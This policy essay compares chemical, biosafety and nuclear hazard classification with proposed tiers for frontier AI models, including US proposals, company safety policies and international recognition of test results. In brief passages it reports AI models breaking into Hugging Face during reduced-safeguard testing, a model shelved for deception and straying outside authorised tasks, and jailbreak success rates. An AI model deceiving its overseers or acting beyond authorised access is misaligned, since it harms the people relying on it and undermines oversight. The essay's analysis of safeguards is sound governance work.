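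A better label would hardly have helped, because the authorities already knew what the chemical was. They needed an official with the power, the money and a deadline to remove it. An AI scheme could fail in the same way if it published accurate tiers but gave nobody the job of checking how companies stored their models. The owner had also disappeared, and an AI company could similarly go bankrupt. If it does, the duty to protect its weights should pass to whoever holds them.

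Ammonium nitrate of this kind belongs in packing group III, the mildest of the three. That is reasonable for a single bag, which is hard to set off, but a packing group doesn't depend on how many bags are in the building. EU law on major accidents does consider quantity, and requires a full safety report and emergency plans for sites with more than 2,500 tonnes of technical-grade ammonium nitrate. An AI tier has the same limitation as a packing group, because a model's tier is the same whether ten copies are running or a million. Duties would therefore have to depend partly on how widely a developer runs the model.

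### Biosafety levels

People who propose AI tiers usually cite two other systems. One is the four biosafety levels for laboratories, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health describe in a joint manual. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Lab coats and a sink for washing hands |
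| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a safety cabinet for procedures that could make germs airborne |
| 3 | Growing tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows inwards, and a cabinet for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone with a shower at the exit |

Biosafety levels grade the containment needed for a piece of work, which depends only partly on the biological agent. Biologists grade the agent separately, in risk groups that reflect how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. The laboratory then considers what its staff plan to do with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American laboratories could test patients' swabs at Level 2 but needed Level 3 to grow the virus.

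An AI hazard tier is therefore closer to a risk group than to a biosafety level. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and at first they covered both models and the protections around them. Biologists avoid that confusion by keeping two scales, and an AI scheme should probably do the same, with one scale for what a model can do and another for how well a company has to contain it.

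### Nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories. Category 1 is for facilities, mainly large reactors, where an accident could seriously affect people outside the site. In Category 2 the serious effects would stay within the site, and in Category 3 they would stay close to the accident. Facilities with too little material for Category 3 fall below the scale.

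For Categories 2 and 3, analysts compare the amount of each radioactive material with a published threshold. If a building holds several materials, they add up the fractions:

sum over materials of (quantity held / threshold quantity)

The building reaches a category when the sum reaches 1. In the 1992 version of the department's standard, the thresholds for plutonium-239 were 8.4 grams for Category 3 and 900 grams for Category 2. A building with 450 grams of plutonium-239 and half the Category 2 threshold of another material would have a sum of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), which puts it in Category 2.

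From Category 3 upwards, the operator has to analyse possible accidents, propose controls and get the department's approval. The analysis must be more thorough in the higher categories. The transport rules instead require everyone with a Group II liquid to use a drum that passes the same test. Controls designed for one building can fit its dangers better, but they take longer to approve and are harder to compare.

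Both systems regulate places, which suits a closed model on its developer's servers because an examiner can visit the data centre as they would a plutonium store. Neither system helps much with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### A hazard scale for the United States

The American proposal of November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, draws on both systems. The document does not name its issuer. It has three parts.

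The first is a common hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set the levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan to implement it.

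The second is a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The precedents are the examiners at large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon staff who work in arms factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. They would deal with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

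The third part covers AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Models would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before deployment. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, gaps in testing and serious incidents. A company could face civil liability and penalties if it knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system.

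The order is sensible because examiners cannot enforce safeguards that nobody has defined. Testing the scale against incidents is also a good idea. For instance, the agencies could check whether their levels would have required better isolation for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

But six months is very short. The GHS took ten years from the Earth Summit to approval, and its drafters started with working laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a different plan for federal rules, argues that even the established weapons and cyber classes lack agreed evaluation methods. It also warns against displacing state laws before the federal replacement can function. In six months, the agencies could probably publish provisional levels and a list of basic safeguards, but not tests that give the same result in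 every laboratory.

Other American proposals attach duties to something other than a hazard level.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Common hazard scale | The model's hazard level | Matching safeguards |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The developer needs approval first |
| GAAIA discussion draft | Revenue above $500 million | The developer publishes its own thresholds and must follow them |
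| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The government may block the model |
| Duty of care, under discussion in the Senate | A request from the commerce secretary | The developer proves that it is taking reasonable steps |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, sets out the terms of the GAAIA draft. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the limits in Anthropic's draft, and its *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the duty of care.

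A duty of care is flexible and does not depend on a perfect scale, but a developer may learn what counted as reasonable only after an accident. Anthropic's trigger has a different weakness, because a model that can help make a biological weapon might not pose an "imminent" risk until someone is using it to make one. That trigger would suit an emergency power better than routine duties. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by California's governor recommends such a power, to shut models down when a catastrophe is imminent. A hazard scale could work alongside an emergency power, as storage rules work alongside fire brigades.

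Developers have to know what triggers their duties. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but did not release it to the public. Some details of weapons tests should stay secret, but the duties should be public so that companies can plan for them and outsiders can see whether the government applies them evenly.

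### What a tier triggers at the companies

OpenAI's policy of April 2025 requires safeguards against severe harm before the company releases a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate ones. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 matches its thresholds with levels of protection against model theft. It recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help with weapons, presumably because a rival or a hostile state could use a stolen copy to help build further models.

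Two cases show a declared tier leading to action. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. It added classifiers that check conversations for help with weapons, required two people to authorise access to the weights, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. At that limited speed, a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file, which gives the company a chance to notice. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. It used one automated monitor to pick out conversations about biology and a second to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

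In both cases the company could still release its product, which probably made it easier to choose the higher level. The companies might have been less cautious if that level had meant cancelling the launch.

The duties have since begun to apply earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026)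 in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

But a company can change its rules when they become inconvenient. Shortly before it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's.

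In a public statement quoted by Hashim and colleagues, critics accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new versions with explanations, but it did weaken the pledges. Its argument about competitors is serious, and is also a good reason to set the duties by law. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, and a rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage.

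Companies sometimes hold back a product when no law requires it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

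A capability tier would not necessarily have stopped that release. The problem was how the model behaved, and a better-behaved model with the same abilities would have been in the same tier. A scheme would therefore need some duties that apply to every tier, such as a minimum standard of behaviour for models that act on their own. Similarly, the transport rules forbid leaking drums in every packing group.

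### Whether good safeguards should lower the tier

Safeguards reduce the risk a model poses, and a developer that has spent a year on them will want credit for that. The transport rules give credit for good packaging by allowing the goods to travel, without changing their classification. Diethyl ether in an excellent drum is still in packing group I, so anyone who transfers it to another container knows how strong the new one must be.

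The American nuclear categories work in a similar way. When analysts refine a facility's category, they can consider the form of the material and whether anything nearby could disperse it. They cannot count ventilation or sprinklers, because those might fail in the accident. But the 1992 standard lets them leave out material in certain certified shipping containers, which must withstand severe crash and fire tests. Explosives are another exception, because packaging can change how they react and therefore how they are classified.

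Few AI safeguards would qualify for exceptions like these, because most do not stay with a stolen or retrained copy. Removing dangerous knowledge, as Moonshot did, needs no exception, because a model that has really lost an ability will do worse when tested with its safeguards off. Other safeguards should count only towards permission to release a model within its tier.

If a tier requires safeguards, there must be a way to test them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For attackers seeking help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

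An authority could set a maximum failure rate for each tier, much as the drop height rises with the packing group. Suppose it wanted no more than a 10% chance of a break in 50 independent attempts. The rate for a single attempt would have to be at most

1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.002

That is 0.2%, about a seventh of the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance of success, but a developer can close the account after a few tries. A test should therefore cover the developer's monitoring as well as the model's refusals.

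Safeguards can also fail after approval. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity scale for such failures, similar to the one security staff use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, by the capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. An authority could use the scale to decide how quickly a developer must respond. The authority might allow a week to repair a minor failure, but require the developer to suspend the service after a severe one. The model's tier would stay the same because its abilities had not changed.

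Tests with the safeguards off also need containment, matched to the highest tier the model might plausibly reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their cyber abilities.

### Whether the duties ignore exposure

Critics object that hazard-based rules restrict things that hurt nobody. A dangerous model that ten vetted researchers use in a sealed laboratory may pose less risk than a weaker one with a million anonymous users. If duties depended only on tier, the regulator could spend more effort on the less risky model.

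The chemical rules partly address this objection by relaxing duties for small bottles and tightening them for large stores. EU cosmetics law instead bans suspected carcinogens by default, but allows particular uses if a scientific committee finds them safe based on evidence about exposure. When titanium dioxide was classified as a suspected carcinogen, the EU still allowed it in loose face powder up to a set concentration, and restricted it in products that people might inhale.

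An AI scheme could do something similar by making the duties depend on both the tier and the form of release. One possible arrangement, with Tier 3 the most severe, is:

| Tier | Use inside the company | Hosted service | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report the tier to the authority | Publish the hazard sheet | Publish the hazard sheet |
| 2 | Protect the weights and monitor agents | Pass a safeguard test; vet customers who want fewer restrictions | Allowed only if the authority approves |
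| 3 | Isolate the model; get approval before wide use | Vetted customers only | Not allowed |

Heron 2, the imaginary open-weight model in Tier 2 for cyberattacks, would need the authority's approval before its developer could release its weights. The authority might agree if defenders stood to gain more than attackers, but another country's authority might refuse on the same evidence. Microsoft wants outside scrutiny to increase with risk, and it wants developers to match their checks on customers' identities to the risk. It also asks whether the law should ban the most dangerous capabilities, just as some goods are too dangerous to be transported at all.

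Exposure should count for less in AI than in chemistry, though, because it can change much faster. Moving 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate takes a ship, while someone who steals a model's weights can copy them worldwide within days. A Tier 3 model therefore needs strong protection even if only ten people use it.

### When a high tier is expensive

Heavy duties also give developers a reason to understate the hazard, as surcharges do for shippers. Suppose the top tier would delay a model by two months, and the developer expects to earn $500 million a month from it. A false low tier would save up to $1 billion. With a 60% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed

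$1 billion / 0.6 ≈ $1.7 billion

At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, fines for a single violation would take more than four and a half years to reach that amount. The example somewhat overstates the temptation, since the company would earn part of the delayed income later and could lose customers if the lie were exposed. But a fixed daily fine is still too small for companies of this size. A penalty based on revenue, or the loss of permission to sell the model, would suit them better.

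A developer can get a low score without lying by stopping its tests as soon as the results look reassuring, and this is probably a greater danger than outright lies. That is another reason to give every model above the compute threshold an official test.

The authority could also make the requirements increase gradually from tier to tier. If Tier 2 required almost nothing and Tier 3 banned most sales, a company with a model near the boundary would dispute every point of its score. If Tier 2 already required weight protection and monitoring, moving to Tier 3 would add less of a burden, so the developer would have less to gain from a dispute. Weakening Tier 3's safeguards would also reduce this incentive, but it would defeat the tier's purpose.

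## Getting other countries to recognise a classification

Once one country has approved a model's tier, other countries can accept it or test the model again. Countries have adopted the two chemical systems to very different extents. Almost every country applies the UN transport rules to goods that arrive by sea or air, but UNITAR (2025) reported in March 2025 that the GHS was still not in operation in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries.

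### From a UN recommendation to binding law

Sodium-ion batteries, a newer alternative to lithium-ion, show how a transport rule spreads. The UN's experts gave them their own entry, UN 3551, in the 23rd edition of the UN Model Regulations (2023). The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) describes how the bodies that run the binding codes then copied the new edition into those codes.

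| Transport | Binding code | Countries in the agreement | Start of the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code | 167 | January 2025 if a country wished, January 2026 for all |
| Air | Technical Instructions of the International Civil Aviation Organization | 193 | January 2025 |
| Road | ADR agreement, mostly European | 54 | January 2025 |
| Rail | RID regulations | 46 | January 2025 |
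| Inland waterways | ADN agreement | 18 | January 2025 |

Most of these countries did not need to debate the rules for sodium-ion batteries in parliament, because they had already agreed to follow the codes. Amendments to the sea code, for example, take effect automatically unless enough countries object. Carriers then do much of the enforcement. About 340 airlines belong to an association whose manual repeats the air rules, so a shipper who ignores them will have trouble finding an airline to carry the goods.

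Land transport within a country is the weak point, because national law governs it and many governments are slow to update their rules. In May 2025 China's two main national standards still referred to the 16th edition. The South American trade bloc Mercosur's road agreement, which applies within Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, follows the 17th edition, from 2011. A container of sodium-ion batteries could therefore arrive in Montevideo under sea rules that list them, then leave by lorry under rules written before they were listed. The United Nations acknowledges that such gaps still cause problems, especially for journeys using several kinds of transport.

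### How a drum's approval crosses a border

An approved steel drum carries a mark such as this one, next to the UN packaging symbol:

1A1/Y1.4/150/26/NL/AB123

The first part, 1A1, means a steel drum with a fixed lid. Y means it is strong enough for packing groups II and III, so it can hold acetone but not diethyl ether. The drum suits liquids up to 1.4 times as dense as water and has passed a pressure test at 150 kilopascals. The remaining parts give the year of manufacture (2026), the country that authorised the mark (NL, the Netherlands) and the maker.

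To get the mark, the maker submits samples of the design for testing. Filled drums have to survive falls, stacking and internal pressure. The Dutch authority, or a body it has appointed, approves the design, and the maker can then put the mark on every drum of that type. A port inspector in Singapore only has to read the mark. The sea code requires a drum with a valid UN mark, whichever country authorised it. American rules allow foreign drums that meet the UN standard, provided the country of manufacture accepts American ones.

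An inspector who doubts the mark needs to know whom to ask. In 2015 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for a public list of the authorities that can authorise the mark. The UN now keeps one on its website, though some countries have not sent in their details.

To accept the drum, Singapore needs only an inspector who can read the mark and a reason to trust the Dutch authority, so it can do without a laboratory. An AI approval could work the same way, with a short code that gives the tier in each hazard class, the laboratory, the approving authority and the fingerprint of the weights.

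### Why the GHS spread more slowly

The GHS covers workplaces, shops and farms as well as transport, and in many countries each has its own ministry and laws. According to the United Nations, adopting it outside transport therefore means amending many legal texts. A country that delays also loses little trade. An exporter can usually sell acetone to a country without a GHS law, but no airline will knowingly carry it with the wrong papers.

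In 2002 governments aimed to have the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) fully in operation by 2008. Persson, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (2017), in *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals*, checked how many countries had implemented it by 1 April 2017. They started from the UN's listing, which had information on only 72 countries, and filled the gaps with industry overviews, web searches and interviews. They excluded transport. They rated implementation "full" if a country had passed binding legislation for workplaces, consumer products and agriculture, and "partial" if it had done so for only some of them. They did not count voluntary standards, and they accepted any edition of the GHS.

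By these criteria, 50 countries had full legislation, 15 had partial legislation and 128 had none. The EU's 28 members made up more than half of the countries with full legislation. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had only partial legislation because they applied the system only to workplaces. The count may have missed a few laws because the searches were mainly in English, though those for Latin America used the system's Spanish name. It also covers only the laws governments had enacted, and what companies do may differ.

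Persson and colleagues then looked for national characteristics associated with having a GHS law. The strongest association was with a rating of government effectiveness, which reflects the quality of a country's civil service and public policy. With the other factors held constant, a country rated one standard deviation higher had about 13 times the odds of having a law. World Trade Organization membership and national income made no clear difference after accounting for the rating. However, rich countries also tend to have effective governments, so the two factors are hard to separate, and the correlation does not prove that effective government leads countries to adopt a law.

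One of their other findings suggests that counting signatures is a poor way to measure adoption. At that time, 147 countries had ratified all three main conventions on chemicals and waste and had named a contact for the UN's voluntary chemicals strategy, but only 54 of them (37%) had any GHS legislation. Signing is easier than rewriting laws and training inspectors. Barbados approved a detailed national strategy in 2013, after a project with UNITAR, but an official told the researchers that most of the planned work had not happened because of a lack of staff, money and political attention.

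Most of the countries that did better than their ratings predicted had a powerful trading partner or bloc to follow. Albania and Georgia were aligning their laws with the EU's. Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had decided on joint legislation through the Eurasian Economic Union. Zambia belonged to no such group but had received years of help from donors.

UNITAR's 2025 figure of more than 120 countries is not much lower than the 2017 figure of 128. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap in adoption clearly remained after eight years. The current target is for every government to adopt the system by 2030. In June 2026 the UN Environment Programme was still reviewing proposed indicators for the wider agreement that contains this target, according to Enviliance's *Latest Developments in the Global Framework on Chemicals (GFC)* (2026).

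Countries show the same lack of capacity in AI. The World Internet Conference used 22 indicators to compare how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. These 24 countries are probably better prepared than the average country, so a scheme that required each member to test models itself would exclude most of the world. It is much easier for a country to accept a foreign laboratory's result, as Singapore accepts the Dutch drum.

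### What the building-block approach allows

Countries that adopt the GHS can choose parts of it, but only within limits that the United Nations sets out.

| What a country might want to do | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Leave out a whole hazard class, such as harm to the ozone layer | Yes |
| Use Categories 1 to 4 for poisons and drop Category 5 | Yes |
| Use Categories 1, 2 and 4 and drop Category 3 | No, because the sequence from Category 1 must have no gaps |
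| Lower the cut-off between Categories 3 and 4 from 300 to 200 mg/kg | No |
| Merge known and presumed carcinogens (1A and 1B) | Yes, if the label keeps the original numbering |
| Merge Categories 2 and 3 and renumber the rest | No |

"Category 3 poison" therefore means the same thing in every country that uses the category, but countries can still label mild hazards differently. The EU left out the lowest category for flammable liquids and American workplace rules kept it, so a liquid with a flash point of 70 °C is a "combustible liquid" in Ohio but has no flammability classification in Germany. This is a good compromise because it lets governments disagree about how much warning people need while agreeing on what each category means.

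An AI scheme could copy these limits almost word for word. A country could adopt the class for cyberattacks and leave out the one for manipulation, or drop Tier 1 if it attaches no duties to that tier. It could not use Tier 2 without Tier 3, or change the minimum score for Tier 3 to suit a national company.

### How adopters have drifted apart

Each country decides when to adopt a new edition of the GHS. UNITAR's *Obstacles and opportunities in GHS implementation and its links to trade* (2022) found editions from the first to the seventh in force across Latin America. Ecuador's rules on storing dangerous goods followed the first, Mexico's workplace rules the fifth and Chile's the seventh. Uruguay's law automatically follows the newest edition. The United States went from the third edition to the seventh in 2024. Most of China's standards still follow the fourth, ChemLinked reports, although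 one that took effect in July 2026 follows the tenth.

That Chinese standard covers desensitised explosives, which manufacturers have wetted or diluted to make them safer to handle. The UN gave them their own class in the sixth edition, so a country that faithfully follows the fifth edition has no such class.

Authorities also keep separate lists of official classifications. Malaysia's list has 662 chemicals, South Korea's 1,500, New Zealand's about 4,800 and Great Britain's an estimated 9,000 (UNITAR, 2025). These four lists are legally binding, while Japan's and Vietnam's are not. The GHS does not require authorities to agree about a particular substance, and they may have different studies or weigh the same studies differently. When the EU's courts annulled the classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen, the judgment changed only EU law, so any other authority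 with the same classification could keep it.

Some countries have added hazards to the UN's list. In 2023 the EU created classes for chemicals that disrupt hormones and for those that persist in the environment and spread easily through water. GHS Pictograms (2026), a reference website, notes that none of these is in the UN's system. The United States has a class for combustible dust that is older than the GHS. The building-block rules restrict how a country may alter the UN's classes, but did not stop the EU from adding new ones. An exporter to Europe now has to consider hormone effects that a buyer elsewhere may never ask about.

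Countries that agree on criteria can still classify the same product differently. AI authorities have an advantage here, because there are few enough frontier models for them to keep one joint list. The list could show each authority's tier for a model side by side, with the evidence, so that a disagreement would be obvious within days. It would also be easy to spot an authority that always gave lower tiers to its own country's models.

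### Shared data and separate decisions

The members of the OECD found a way to cooperate that does not depend on a common classification. In the 1970s, different national rules threatened to make companies repeat the same safety tests in one country after another. The OECD's answer, a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, is the subject of a case study in the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. It works in this way:

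1. The member countries agree on test guidelines, which describe how to carry out each kind of study.
2. Laboratories follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on planning, recording and archiving their work. American regulators wrote the first such rules in the 1970s, after they discovered that some laboratories had faked or mishandled animal studies.
3. Each country inspects its own laboratories. Every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries visits to check the inspectors.
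4. If a study meets these conditions, the other countries must accept its data. This has been binding on members since 1981.

Companies can tell the OECD's secretariat when a country rejects a study that it should have accepted. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997. Seven of them are full participants (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand), but China is not.

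Governments must accept the data, but each remains free to decide what to do about them. For instance, the EU withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater pollution, while American regulators kept it on the market. The system could not have prevented that disagreement, but it does mean that a rat study done for one regulator need not be repeated for another.

The savings are large because chemical tests are expensive. The health and environmental tests for one new pesticide ingredient cost about €21.5 million. From surveys of companies, the OECD estimated that without its programme a second country would refuse 35% of such data. The average bill for repeated tests would therefore be roughly

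0.35 × €21.5 million ≈ €7.5 million

for each additional country. Across pesticides, disinfectants and industrial chemicals, the OECD put the net saving to governments and industry at about €309 million a year. The programme cost around €8 million. It also spared more than 32,000 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. The €309 million covers the OECD's whole chemicals programme, although nearly all of it comes from tests that companies did not have to repeat. It also depends on companies' guesses about a world without the system. On the other hand, it leaves out the cost of delays, which industry sources thought could be about as large again.

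### Whether AI test results could travel in the same way

For AI, delay would probably matter more than the cost of the tests. If three countries each wanted four weeks with a model and tested it one after another, the developer would wait twelve weeks instead of four. A successful model would probably lose far more in sales during that time than the tests cost. Countries could test at the same time, but then three laboratories would hold a version of the model without safeguards, and the weights could leak from any of them. Developers and security officials therefore both have a reason to prefer one good test.

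The rules on laboratory conduct would be the easiest part of the OECD system to copy. AI laboratories can already keep the necessary records. Accreditation bodies in many countries, including China and the United States, already recognise each other's approval of ordinary testing laboratories under a common international standard. They would need new technical criteria for AI, but not a new diplomatic agreement.

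Test guidelines are the hard part of getting countries to accept each other's results. OECD countries could promise to accept each other's data because they had first agreed on the methods. AI institutes have not yet shown how often two laboratories would put the same model in the same tier, and a government would be unwise to commit to accepting results of unknown reliability. It would be sensible to measure how often laboratories agree on each test first, then accept results only from tests on which they agree often enough. Hacking tasks with a clear right answer could meet that standard years before controlled trials in biology do.

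Old data would also need different treatment for AI models than for chemicals. A sound rat study from 1995 is still useful because the chemical has not changed, but an AI result from eighteen months ago may no longer show what people can get from the same weights. The duty to accept a result should therefore have an expiry date, and a country should be able to refuse the result earlier by showing that a better test exists.

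Access to closed models is also a problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly kept new ones from Britain's institute. Data-sharing would at least let a country in that position see results from a laboratory that did have access. But it would also give the developer less reason to let a second laboratory test the model. The rules could deal with this by having a few laboratories repeat a random sample of tests, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked some of the pollution auditors' readings.

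### What AI cooperation has produced so far

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is AI's closest equivalent to the OECD's test-guideline programme. It began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its three joint exercises found many ways that test settings can change a score. The members have not promised to accept each other's results.

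The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. Outside auditors can certify companies under it, and customers in many countries recognise the certificate. However, the standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records, so two companies could both be certified when only one has a model that can attack a power grid. ISO has an advantage over the network because American, European and Chinese experts all take part in its committees. It would be a reasonable body to standardise definitions and test procedures once somebody has shown that they work.

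Recent political declarations are more general. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help institutes check their tests against real cases.

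In a speech two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is enough to agree on principles or create a committee, but judging by how long the GHS took, a classification system would take longer.

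The proposal closest to the OECD's system came from Microsoft in December 2026. It asked governments to align their test specifications, standards of evidence and evaluator qualifications, to test models jointly, and to recognise credible assessments from abroad "where requirements and methods are equivalent". That condition is the hardest part, because nobody has yet defined equivalence for AI tests. Microsoft sells AI worldwide and would save time if one assessment were enough. Its interest is no reason to dismiss the idea, since the OECD counts strong industry support among the reasons for its own success.

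There is also some support in China. The World Internet Conference's report recommends coordinating evaluations so that they produce comparable evidence that others can review. Writers from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance drafted it with a Cambridge researcher as one of three co-leads, and the contributors included staff of Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. They wrote as individuals and the report does not represent any government's position, but it shows that experts from both sides can describe the first step in similar terms.

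### What the large powers stand to gain or lose

Many of the leading developers are based in the United States, and they would benefit if other countries accepted American tests. But a reciprocal system would require the US government to accept foreign tests too. It would also have to trust foreign laboratories with confidential results, and perhaps with access to models that it considers strategic assets. American officials would be very unlikely to let a Chinese institute examine an unreleased American model.

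The EU has a large market and few frontier developers, so it depends on information from companies elsewhere and would gain a lot from shared data. Its record in chemicals suggests it would adopt an international scheme fully, persuade its neighbours to do the same and then add classes of its own. Manipulation would be an obvious candidate for a new class, because the EU's Code of Practice already covers it.

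Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and a tier that foreign buyers trusted could help to sell services based on those models. But a duty attached to a tier, such as a ban on publishing Tier 3 weights, would burden a company like Moonshot much more than American companies that sell access to closed models. Beijing could reasonably see such a ban as a trade barrier presented as a safety measure. This is another reason to agree on the tiers internationally and leave the duties to each country, as the GHS does.

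A laboratory in a third country could reduce the suspicion that governments favour their own companies' models. Singapore, for example, has helped to run all three of the network's exercises and takes part in the OECD's data system. Open-weight models are the best starting point because no one has to grant access to them. American and British government testers have already measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's K3 without needing Beijing's permission, and Chinese institutes can do the same with any open-weight American model.

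### Tests that depend on secrets

A regulator in an OECD country can read a foreign chemical study in full, including its methods. Tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon are harder to share, because a good question about a pathogen may reveal which step its author thinks is hardest. Governments will not send such questions to their rivals, and some may not send them to their allies.

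Authorities could instead keep their questions secret and exchange only results. Two authorities could check the quality of each other's tests by each running their own on the same five open-weight models and comparing the rankings. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking less than 1% of the time.

A matching order would be weaker evidence than this suggests, though, because stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything. A test of biology and a test of algebra might rank the five models identically. The authorities should choose models with similar general ability but different amounts of biological knowledge, such as several versions of one model, each with more of that knowledge removed. They would also have to compare which models each authority puts above the cut-off, because two tests can rank models in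 the same order but set the cut-off at different points.

Even then, each side would have to trust the other to report honestly on closed models, because it could only test open-weight models itself. An agreement between rivals would probably have to leave out their most secret tests at first.

### Files without customs

Transport rules work partly because a drum of chemicals has to pass through a port, where customs officers can check it. But someone in a country that forbids public release of a top-tier model can download it from a server in a country that allows it, without going through customs. The closest substitutes for the port are the sites that host models and the cloud companies that run them. Microsoft wants governments to agree on a minimum set of identity checks for customers who buy very large amounts of computing power or get special access to risky capabilities, so that criminals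 cannot pick the country with the laxest rules.

When a government fails to adopt the GHS, most of the harm falls on its own workers, who handle chemicals without proper labels. But a government that lets a company publish the weights of a very dangerous model puts people in every country at risk. It is disappointing that more than 120 countries have not adopted the GHS, but a single country outside an AI scheme could defeat a rule against publishing top-tier weights.

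Only a few countries matter for now, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China. A scheme would cover nearly all frontier models where they are developed if both countries joined, but very few without them, even if it had 150 other members. More countries could matter as training gets cheaper.

### A treaty, shared data or market pressure

A binding treaty could require members to secure the weights of top-tier models and forbid their publication. A weaker agreement would not stop a country that saw an advantage in hosting them. The transport codes show that members can update a treaty's rules without ratifying each change. But the negotiators of those codes did not have to resolve a contest between two rival powers, and an AI treaty without the United States or China would miss its main purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which did include rival powers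 and created its own inspectors, took more than a decade to negotiate. Even ratification might not be enough, since many countries in the GHS survey had ratified chemical conventions but never passed the laws needed to make classification work.

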